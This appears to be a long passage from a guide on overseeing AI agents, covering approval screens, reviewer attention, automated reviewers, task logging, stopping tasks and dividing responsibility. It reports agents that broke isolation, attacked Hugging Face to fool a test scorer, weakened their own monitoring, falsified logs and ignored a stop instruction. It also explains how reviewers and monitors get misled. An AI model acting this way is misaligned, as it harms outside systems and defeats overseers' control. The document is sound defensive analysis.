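The person can approve the plan before the work starts, approve individual actions, watch the work and interrupt it, or review it afterwards. These options differ most when the agent changes its plan. Suppose the manager approved a plan that uses only the sales summary, the ledger and competitors' prices. Halfway through, the agent finds that the summary leaves out refunds and turns to the customer records.

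| Kind of oversight | What the person can catch | What happens when the agent turns to the customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A misread goal, an unnecessary data source | Nothing, unless software compares each step with the plan |
| Approving single actions | A bad step, before it takes effect | The person gets a request, but may not see why it matters |
| Watching and interrupting | A change of direction during the work | The person can stop the agent if they notice in time |
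| Reviewing afterwards | Patterns across the whole task | The person finds out after the agent has read the records |

People seem to read plans more closely than requests for single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless, and the user just wanted the task done differently, so the figures don't show that people catch more dangers when they review plans. Approving a plan limits the agent only if the plan lists systems, recipients and subagents in a form that software can check, and the software pauses the task when a step departs from the list.

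One attentive person can oversee one agent by watching it instead of approving each step, provided the agent obeys. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Users still tend to move towards watching as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The software vendor Cosmic, describing the same study, puts the share at over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes as a sign that oversight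 changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

Reviewing afterwards is enough for steps that someone can undo, such as saving a draft in an internal folder. These reviews also show the operator which steps should have required approval.

### Criteria for an approval point

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misread its task may also misjudge whether to ask. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need approval include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

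Each of the following is a reason to ask:

- *The action is irreversible.* Nobody can recall an email or a payment, so a later review comes too late.
- *It affects outsiders.* The gym member who lost first place on the waitlist had no chance to object.
- *It moves data across a boundary*, for example out of the company or from one department's system into another's.
- *It widens the agent's access.* One approval then affects every later step.
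- *It creates a new subagent.* As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a subagent receives the coordinating agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so the whole task looks authorised. The handoff is the best moment to notice that the user never asked for it.

The table applies these criteria to the manager's original one-line request.

| Step | Irreversible | Affects outsiders | Crosses a data boundary | Widens access | New subagent | Approval |
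|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read customer records | No | Only if the data spreads | Yes | No, the account already opens them | No | Ask the owner of the customer data |
| 2. Query the finance database | No | No | No, if the manager may see the figures | No | No | None, because access rules can decide |
| 3. Search the web for prices | Yes, the search words leave the company | No | Yes | No | No | Approve a list of sites once, and ask about any other |
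| 4. Hand the charts to a subagent | No | No | Only if it gets more than totals | No | Yes | Approve a chart subagent with totals once, and ask if a request differs |
| 5. Email the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ask every time |

Steps 3 and 4 meet at least one criterion, but they recur every quarter in the same form, so one decision can cover many runs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach to network access for the company's programming agent, Codex. The rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

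The approver also needs the authority to approve the step. The manager can approve the email, but not the use of customer records if someone else is responsible for them. With the rewritten instruction, the agent no longer opens those records and the sites are already on a list, so only the email needs a new decision each quarter.

### How many requests a person can handle

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each makes 40 consequential tool calls a day. If every call needs approval, people receive 2,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes nearly 17 hours. The company would need at least two people who did nothing else, and the agents would have to wait whenever those people were away.

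If a rule sends only 3% of the calls to a reviewer, the reviewer has 60 requests to check, which takes 30 minutes. But nobody sees the other 1,940 calls before they take effect, so safety depends on the rule. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 calls are harmful and the rule sends 18 of them to the reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only those 18, because the other two are never reviewed. A reviewer who refuses 80% of harmful requests would stop about 14, or 72% of all the harmful calls (0.9 × 0.8).

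The rule can use the five criteria or a score for the path so far, if the operator has one. Before relying on the rule, the operator should have someone read a random sample of the calls it does not pass on. If two of 1,940 such calls are harmful, a sample of 100 would include a harmful call only about 10% of the time, so the sampling has to continue for weeks before finding none is good evidence that the rule works.

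### How carefully people review

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its earlier post on Claude Code and 97% in August 2026. Such high rates don't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which reads every request it gets, approves about 99%.

Users' choice of settings is stronger evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was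 uninformative (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic also measured attention directly in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it used the result to justify making its automated check the default. Even so, the decline within a session is a concern for the company with 50 agents, where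 a reviewer taking 30 seconds per request would reach the fiftieth after 25 minutes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. In Yan's experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

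The three groups approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the out-of-task actions put to them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. The 67% covers only the actions that those rules sent back to the participants, and Yan recruited part of this group later without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less certain. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. More than 80% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have liked the idea. That explanation is less convincing for the 35% of the first group who let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. People in the first group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

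Many companies are removing approvals. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that in an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said AI in their organisations now decides and acts alone where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation without anyone checking its work. Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor, and the only expert it quotes works for Illumio, a security vendor. The answers also don't show whether the companies replaced the approvals with another control.

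### Whether approval is only a formality

Kaptein and colleagues object that a reviewer given a lot of context and little time may only rubber-stamp requests. They add that many agents produce more requests than people can review, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look innocent. They propose asking for approval selectively, after software has evaluated the agent's sequence of steps, and showing the reviewer the relevant history. The evidence for improving requests is stronger than the evidence for reducing their number.

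Reducing the number of prompts may help, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's testers became less careful as prompts accumulated, but about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, the group with the automated reviewer received 10 requests, compared with 18 for the first group, and still blocked slightly less of the out-of-task activity (54% compared with 60%).

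Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of showing more information on the approval screen. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows. The file name looks ordinary and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a normal prompt gives no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers, split evenly among four screens, made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

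| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

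About three-quarters of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, first the exact action and then the user's instructions and the history. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens could be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When violations depended on several earlier steps, the volunteers did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests on each. Half of all the requests they reviewed contained a violation, and someone who sees one in a thousand would probably be less alert.

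Selective approval can therefore be much more than a formality when reviewers see the history, but even with the best screen they let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. The times in the table also suggest that 30 seconds per decision is slightly too low when the screen shows the history.

### What the approval screen must contain

Hossain and colleagues derive four principles. The screen should repeat the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect in one sentence, and let the reviewer check every claim against the recorded events. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that prompts should make reversibility clearer, and that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For the email to the board, the screen might read:

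Suppose a user tells an agent not to open customer records, and the agent later asks for approval to email a sales report to the board's mailing list. The approval request shows the user's original instruction and notes that two of the nine addresses are outside the company. It explains that the attached report contains a table the agent built from customer records in step 12, so sending it would release 40 customers' names outside the company in an email that nobody can recall. The user can open step 12, the table or the full attachment to check this, and the request notes that there is no record of which files the chart subagent read. The user can then approve the email, reject it, or reject it and bar the agent from using customer records in this task.

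The facts on the screen have to come from the operator's own records, because an agent that has misunderstood its task or is following an injected instruction will describe the email as routine. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a Google DeepMind warning about attacks that exploit automation bias with harmless-looking summaries, or that flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading. The line for missing records matters because without it a reviewer would assume that the subagent did nothing unusual.

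Approval should cover only the action shown to the approver. If the agent changes an email's attachment afterwards, the software has to request approval again. One of the example policies in Kaptein and colleagues' framework is too broad because it lets an agent act externally once any human approval appears in the path. Taken literally, that policy would let the agent send an email because someone had approved a web search.

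In this example, though, the software has already detected that the agent broke an explicit rule, so it should block the email without human approval. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions by itself, the number of harmful actions that took effect fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. People are more useful when the records are incomplete or the instruction is ambiguous.

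### Automated reviewers

A second model can take over many of the remaining decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how OpenAI does this for Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. The reviewing model reads the other 720, approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asks the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have received all 720 requests.

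How much these reviewers catch depends on how clear the case is. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of constructed cases in which the agent went too far on its own initiative. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which Anthropic's reviewer missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without a check.

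Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second reviewer with independent errors would reduce that to 1%, but adding an identical one would leave it near 10%. In both companies' systems, the reviewer is a model from the same developer as the agent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite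 the code's recorded history. An overeager agent misreads the request in much the same way when it proposes the action.

People don't necessarily catch the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer misses. Anthropic's testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Six refusals is a small number, but the difference in rates suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the reviewer.

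Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations and the tool results from the reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. The agent then can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach the reviewer. But when the agent tries to delete a file, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the file's name in a search result or made it up. A reviewer from another developer might also help, although neither company reports testing this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.

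Trębacz and colleagues do not expect automated review to provide guarantees. In their tests, attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intent could make a request sound harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

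Referring a case to a person can also undo a correct decision. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Where a rule is clear, the approver should not be able to override it with one click. Anthropic's reviewer now never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

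An operator can test its human reviewers much as Anthropic tested its paid participants, by occasionally replacing a real request with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one and counting how many of these imitations they refuse. The same test will show which imitations the automated reviewer misses and whether the human reviewers after it catch any of them.

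## Recording the steps, detecting trouble and stopping a task

Most of an agent's steps take effect without prior approval, so the operator needs a record of what the agent did and has to check it quickly enough to stop a task that is going wrong.

### What the record should contain

The record of a task begins with the goal in the user's own words, the user's name and the authorised scope. Each step then needs an entry with:

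- the subgoal the agent was pursuing
- the tool call, with its input, output and exact time
- the agent that made the call and, for a subagent, its parent
- an identifier for the credential it used
- the earlier entries whose output it used
- any approval, including who gave it and what the screen showed them

The record should also include refused requests, because several refusals in a row may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a limit.

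Suppose the report agent has worked from the manager's original one-line request. The three entries below belong to the same task, number 318.

| | Entry 12 | Entry 31 | Entry 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | 14:20 | 14:41 |
| Agent | Report agent | Chart subagent (parent: report agent) | Report agent |
| Subgoal | Find sales by region | Draw the charts | Send the report to the board |
| Tool call | Query to the customer database | Chart tool | Email to nine addresses |
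| Input | Purchases from July to September | Output of entry 12 | Report containing the output of entry 31 |
| Output | 40 customers' names and purchases | Chart labelled with the 40 names | Mail server accepted the message |
| Credential | Database token D7 | Chart token C2 | Mail token M4 |
| Approval | None required | None required | Manager at 14:40, who saw the message but not the attachment |

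If a director asks why the report names customers, someone can follow the inputs back from entry 47 to entry 31 and then to entry 12, where the agent read the names. They can also search for other steps that used the output of entry 12 to see whether the names went anywhere else. The recorded credentials show the operator which tokens to revoke, and the approval record shows that the manager never saw the chart.

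A subagent's input may come from somewhere other than its parent. If the subagent had found the names in a shared folder, its parent would still be the report agent, but tracing the input would lead to whoever saved the file there.

The subgoal is the agent's own explanation and may be wrong, but software outside the agent can record the rest. In the ITPro article, Paul Cragg of NormCyber advises companies to log every action at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and to check results against that log instead of the agent's summary. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring in October after treating routine instructions as permission, and that one then denied it.

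### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Without a task record, the company still has a database log with a query at 14:02 and a mail log with a message at 14:41. Neither log contains the manager's request, and only the times connect the two entries. With 50 agents running, matching times is mostly guesswork. Companies often keep even their lists of agents in several places. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 60% of respondents used a standalone database to list their agents, 42% an identity provider and 34% an internal service registry, with some using more than one. The scaffolding can solve much of the matching problem by attaching the task number to every tool call and passing it to every subagent.

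Logs can also be too large for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the OpenAI incident described below, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. METR's investigators therefore had other agents do most of the reading. Those agents made mistakes. For example, they left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity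 by its agents and expects this to take months.

A third problem is that individual entries can look normal, even to someone who reads every line. Entry 12 shows a valid account running a permitted query, and it would look the same if a finance analyst had run it. Security tools that look for stolen passwords or unknown devices wouldn't flag it. The evidence is in the connection between entries 12, 31 and 47, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

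### What companies say they can see

In the October survey mentioned earlier, 84% of the IT and security decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility without saying they could see and audit every action. Help Net Security names no sponsor for the survey.

Both answers can be honest, because a company may know that its report agent can open the customer database without being able to reconstruct what the agent did there. Results were bleaker in Netskope (2026), where 94% of respondents reported gaps in their view of AI activity and 91% said they find out what an agent did only after it has acted. Netskope sells security products, and its questions and respondents differ from those in the October survey, so the figures don't show whether visibility has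 improved or worsened.

A company's own opinion of how well it can see what its agents do is weak evidence. Zack Korman, the security executive quoted earlier, points out in ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still didn't catch its agents. He suggests asking whether a company would notice. An operator can test this by having an agent take a harmless but forbidden action, such as opening a dummy customer file, and timing how long someone takes to respond.

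### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other.

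METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

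| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an earlier message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
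| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the service that hosted the board | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
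| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, connected its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI published a disclosure |

The June alert worked, since it led responders to both the evaluation and the message board. The mistake was letting the run continue. Stopping it might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, but it would have given responders a reason to find out what the message board meant before anyone started new runs.

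Information also didn't reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it in June. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They dealt with a compromised server, and rebuilding it incidentally wiped the board. OpenAI had trained the internal model while agents were already using the earlier board. Rebuilding the server did not change that model, and agents built on it had a new board by 8 July.

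Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The July alert concerned activity inside OpenAI. Responders connected this activity to the breach when they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The connection would have been harder to make if OpenAI had deleted everything the agents left behind.

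The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review old records of its own tests, and that Anthropic found three similar cases in which its models had broken into real companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed at the time.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company had used them mainly on internal coding work and that they were not active in these evaluations. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its current monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the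 breach of Hugging Face.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. During its investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the replay was an easy test for them. An incident in September is better evidence because the outcome wasn't known in advance. A model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

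OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that runs simple checks on a lot of activity and examines a little of it thoroughly. Classifiers check signals inside the model, a reviewing model examines what they flag, and investigating agents reconstruct the remaining cases before a person gets an alert. Diario TI adds that the reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers do not flag. With this sample, if the classifiers always miss a certain kind of behaviour, the reviewing model has a 92% chance of receiving at least one example after 50 occurrences (1 − 0.95^50), but only a 5% chance after a single one.

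Smaller operators can start with alerts that need no model. Triggers should include a tool call to a system outside the scope, a subagent without a recorded parent, a run of refused requests, and a gap in the record while the agent is still working.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has narrowed its research systems' access to networks, required stronger isolation for risky code and extended chain-of-thought monitoring, which it aims to apply to every workload that gives a model tools. It says the stricter standards have brought great cost and delays to its research.

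The most severe alerts now page OpenAI staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is the most useful change for other operators. It reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end them automatically when nobody answers a page.

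Thirty minutes is too long for many office tasks. In the example, the report agent took only 39 minutes from reading the customer records to sending the email. An operator could pause such a task automatically as soon as a serious alert arrives, because delaying a report usually does little harm.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked on seven agreed questions, mostly about the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The account of the June decision and the missing monitors therefore comes from OpenAI, and METR did not verify it.

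OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR writes that the deletions did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it values at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgements about drafting and redaction.

The records had flaws. Transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. As far as METR could find, all of these falsifications were small tests. The agents that analysed the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that these agents had misled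 it. Exact times and a separate log kept by each tool would have made both the records and the agents' analysis easier to check.

### The reported "tens of thousands" of breaches

A November article in ITPro said, without naming a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of agent-related security breaches. The figure goes back at least to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 26 September, which doesn't call them breaches. Mills cites unnamed sources who described tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include failed attempts to get past safeguards and some tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

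Such a total can come from a low rate. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent causes harm in ordinary use, but it suggests that developers have far more cases than people can examine individually.

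### Stopping a task and everything it started

A stop button that ends only the main agent may leave most of the task running. Suppose the owner of the customer data gets an alert at 14:10, eight minutes after entry 12, and stops the report agent. By then, the agent has started the chart subagent and scheduled a draft of the report to go to the board at 14:30.

The subagent has its own token and copy of the customer table, so it finishes the chart at 14:20 and saves it in a shared folder, where another agent may use it. At 14:30, the mail server sends the draft, because ending the agent did not cancel the message. The database token works until its two hours are up. Because the owner's screen shows "Stopped", nobody is looking for any of this activity.

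A complete stop has to cover the whole task:

1. *Block new actions.* The software between the agents and their tools refuses every call with task number 318. Doing this first also covers subagents that the operator has not yet found.
2. *Revoke the credentials.* This includes every token that the agents passed on. Some services accept a token until it expires without asking whether someone has revoked it, so the operator should know in advance which ones do this and block the account there.
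3. *Halt the agents.* The parent entries lead from the report agent to the last subagent. Pausing them is better than deleting them immediately, because their working files may be evidence.
4. *Cancel queued actions*, such as scheduled emails, automatic retries and requests waiting for another agent.
5. *Preserve the record.* Someone copies the logs, files and agents' notes to a place the agents can't reach.
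6. *Reverse what can be reversed.* The operator can restore a changed database or remove the chart from the shared folder, but can't recall an email that has left the company.
7. *Check that everything has stopped.* The operator looks for new activity under the task number and for accounts, files or scheduled jobs that the agents created.

Software should carry out the first four steps together, within seconds. The last step can take much longer. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Revoking only the tokens on the original list would have missed such cases.

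Stopping a task partway can cause damage. If an agent is stopped after deleting a table's old rows but before writing the new ones, the table is left incomplete. The operator should group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, and should rehearse the whole procedure. According to a June press release tied to the data-recovery company Rubrik and carried by AAP, only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions. Rubrik sells recovery products, but the figure is plausible because many actions, such as payments and messages, cannot easily be reversed.

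The person on duty needs the authority to stop a task without first asking the manager who wants the report. Restarting the task should be harder, and whoever approves it should be able to explain what caused the problem and what has changed since. Rebuilding the server is not enough if the same agent will use it.

### How much to record

A complete record of task 318 would be valuable to an attacker because it would contain 40 customers' names and everything else the agent read. It would also show what employees asked for and which requests they approved, and managers may be tempted to use that to monitor staff.

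Passwords and keys are the worst things to store in a task record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. The record should therefore contain an identifier such as "D7" and never the token itself. Secrets also turn up in unexpected places, such as error messages and web addresses, so software should remove them from inputs and outputs before storing anything.

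Recording too little can also prevent an operator from notifying the people affected by an incident. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. OpenAI had anonymised the images before using them for training, so it could not match them to accounts or notify the users individually. An operator can avoid this problem by replacing names with codes and keeping the key in a separate system that only a few people can open during an investigation. This protects users' privacy less than anonymisation would.

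For large files, the record often needs only a *fingerprint* instead of a copy. This is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. An investigator can use it to confirm that the attachment in entry 47 is the report saved on the manager's computer. Fingerprints are poor at hiding short values such as customer numbers, because someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

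Deleting content early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. The first known post on OpenAI's message board dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the record of how the incident began. A reasonable compromise is to keep the facts about each step, such as its time, agent, credential and links, for a year or more, and the full inputs and outputs for perhaps three months, with much tighter access. An alert should suspend deletion for the task that triggered it and for every task that used that task's output.

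## Assigning responsibility among developers, operators and users

A good record shows which agent took each step, but not who is responsible for the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a payment approval system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each act within a limited scope, but the outcome is wrong. The error comes from a chain of decisions and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused it.

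The agencies leave the details open. Suppose a clerk asks the agents to pay Harbour Supplies what the company owes it. The planning agent finds an approved invoice for $18,000 and asks the retrieval agent for the supplier's bank account. The database also lists Harbour Supplies North, a separate company. The search tool returns the most recently updated entry, which is for Harbour Supplies North, without indicating that there is another match. The execution agent confirms that the invoice is approved, that the amount is under its limit and that the account belongs to an approved supplier, then pays the wrong company.

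The maker of the search tool could have made it report both matches. The developer could have made the execution agent compare the name on the invoice with the name on the account. The operator could have required a person's approval for payments of this size, and the clerk could have given the invoice number. As with the plane ticket to Japan, each can blame the others. If the company assigns responsibility only afterwards, it may well blame the clerk, because she is the only person in the record.

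### Who can foresee, prevent, detect and repair a failure

A fairer method is to assign duties before anything goes wrong, according to what each party can know and do. The table adds a fourth party, the *tool supplier*, which provides a tool the agent uses.

| Kind of failure | Who can foresee it | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its goal or leaves its scope | Developer, from testing | Operator, with limits; developer, with training | Operator | Operator reverses the action, developer corrects the agent |
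| The agent has more access than it needs | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Text from outsiders redirects the agent | Developer and operator | Developer, by design; operator, by separating tasks | Operator | Operator |
| A tool returns a wrong or ambiguous result | Tool supplier | Tool supplier; operator, with a second check | Operator, by comparing results | Tool supplier fixes the tool, operator corrects the records |
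| Permitted steps add up to harm | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| A user asks for something harmful | User | User; operator, by refusing | Operator, or the developer if the user spreads the requests across operators | Operator |
| The agent damages an outsider's system | Developer and operator | Operator, with network limits | Operator or the outsider | The outsider, once it knows |

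If a cell names one party, that party has the duty. If it names two, the one that can act with less effort should go first, and the other should give it the information it needs. In the payment example, the tool supplier can fix the ambiguous search once for all its customers, so that each operator doesn't have to build its own check. But the supplier doesn't know whether a customer will use the result to choose a photograph or a bank account, so customers can reasonably expect it only to show both matches. Only the operator knows that money depends on the answer, so the operator should do the second check.

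In the last row, the outsider can fix its system only if someone tells it about the vulnerability. The operator therefore has a duty to notify people outside its company, including those with whom it has no contract.

These duties follow from the table:

| Party | Before the work starts | While the agent works | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for out-of-scope behaviour and publish the results with the test conditions; provide working controls for limits, approval and stopping | Look for harmful goals that span several operators; warn operators about new weaknesses | Correct the agent and tell every operator that uses it |
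| Tool supplier | Describe accurately what the tool reads, changes and returns; announce changes in advance | Return errors and ambiguous matches as such, without guessing | Fix the tool and name the faulty versions |
| Operator | Set the scope, access and approval points; name a person who answers for each agent | Monitor the whole sequence and stop it if necessary | Reverse what it can; notify the people harmed, the developer and the tool supplier |
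| User | Describe the result wanted; request only what they are entitled to | Answer the agent's questions; read what they approve | Report odd results promptly and keep the evidence |

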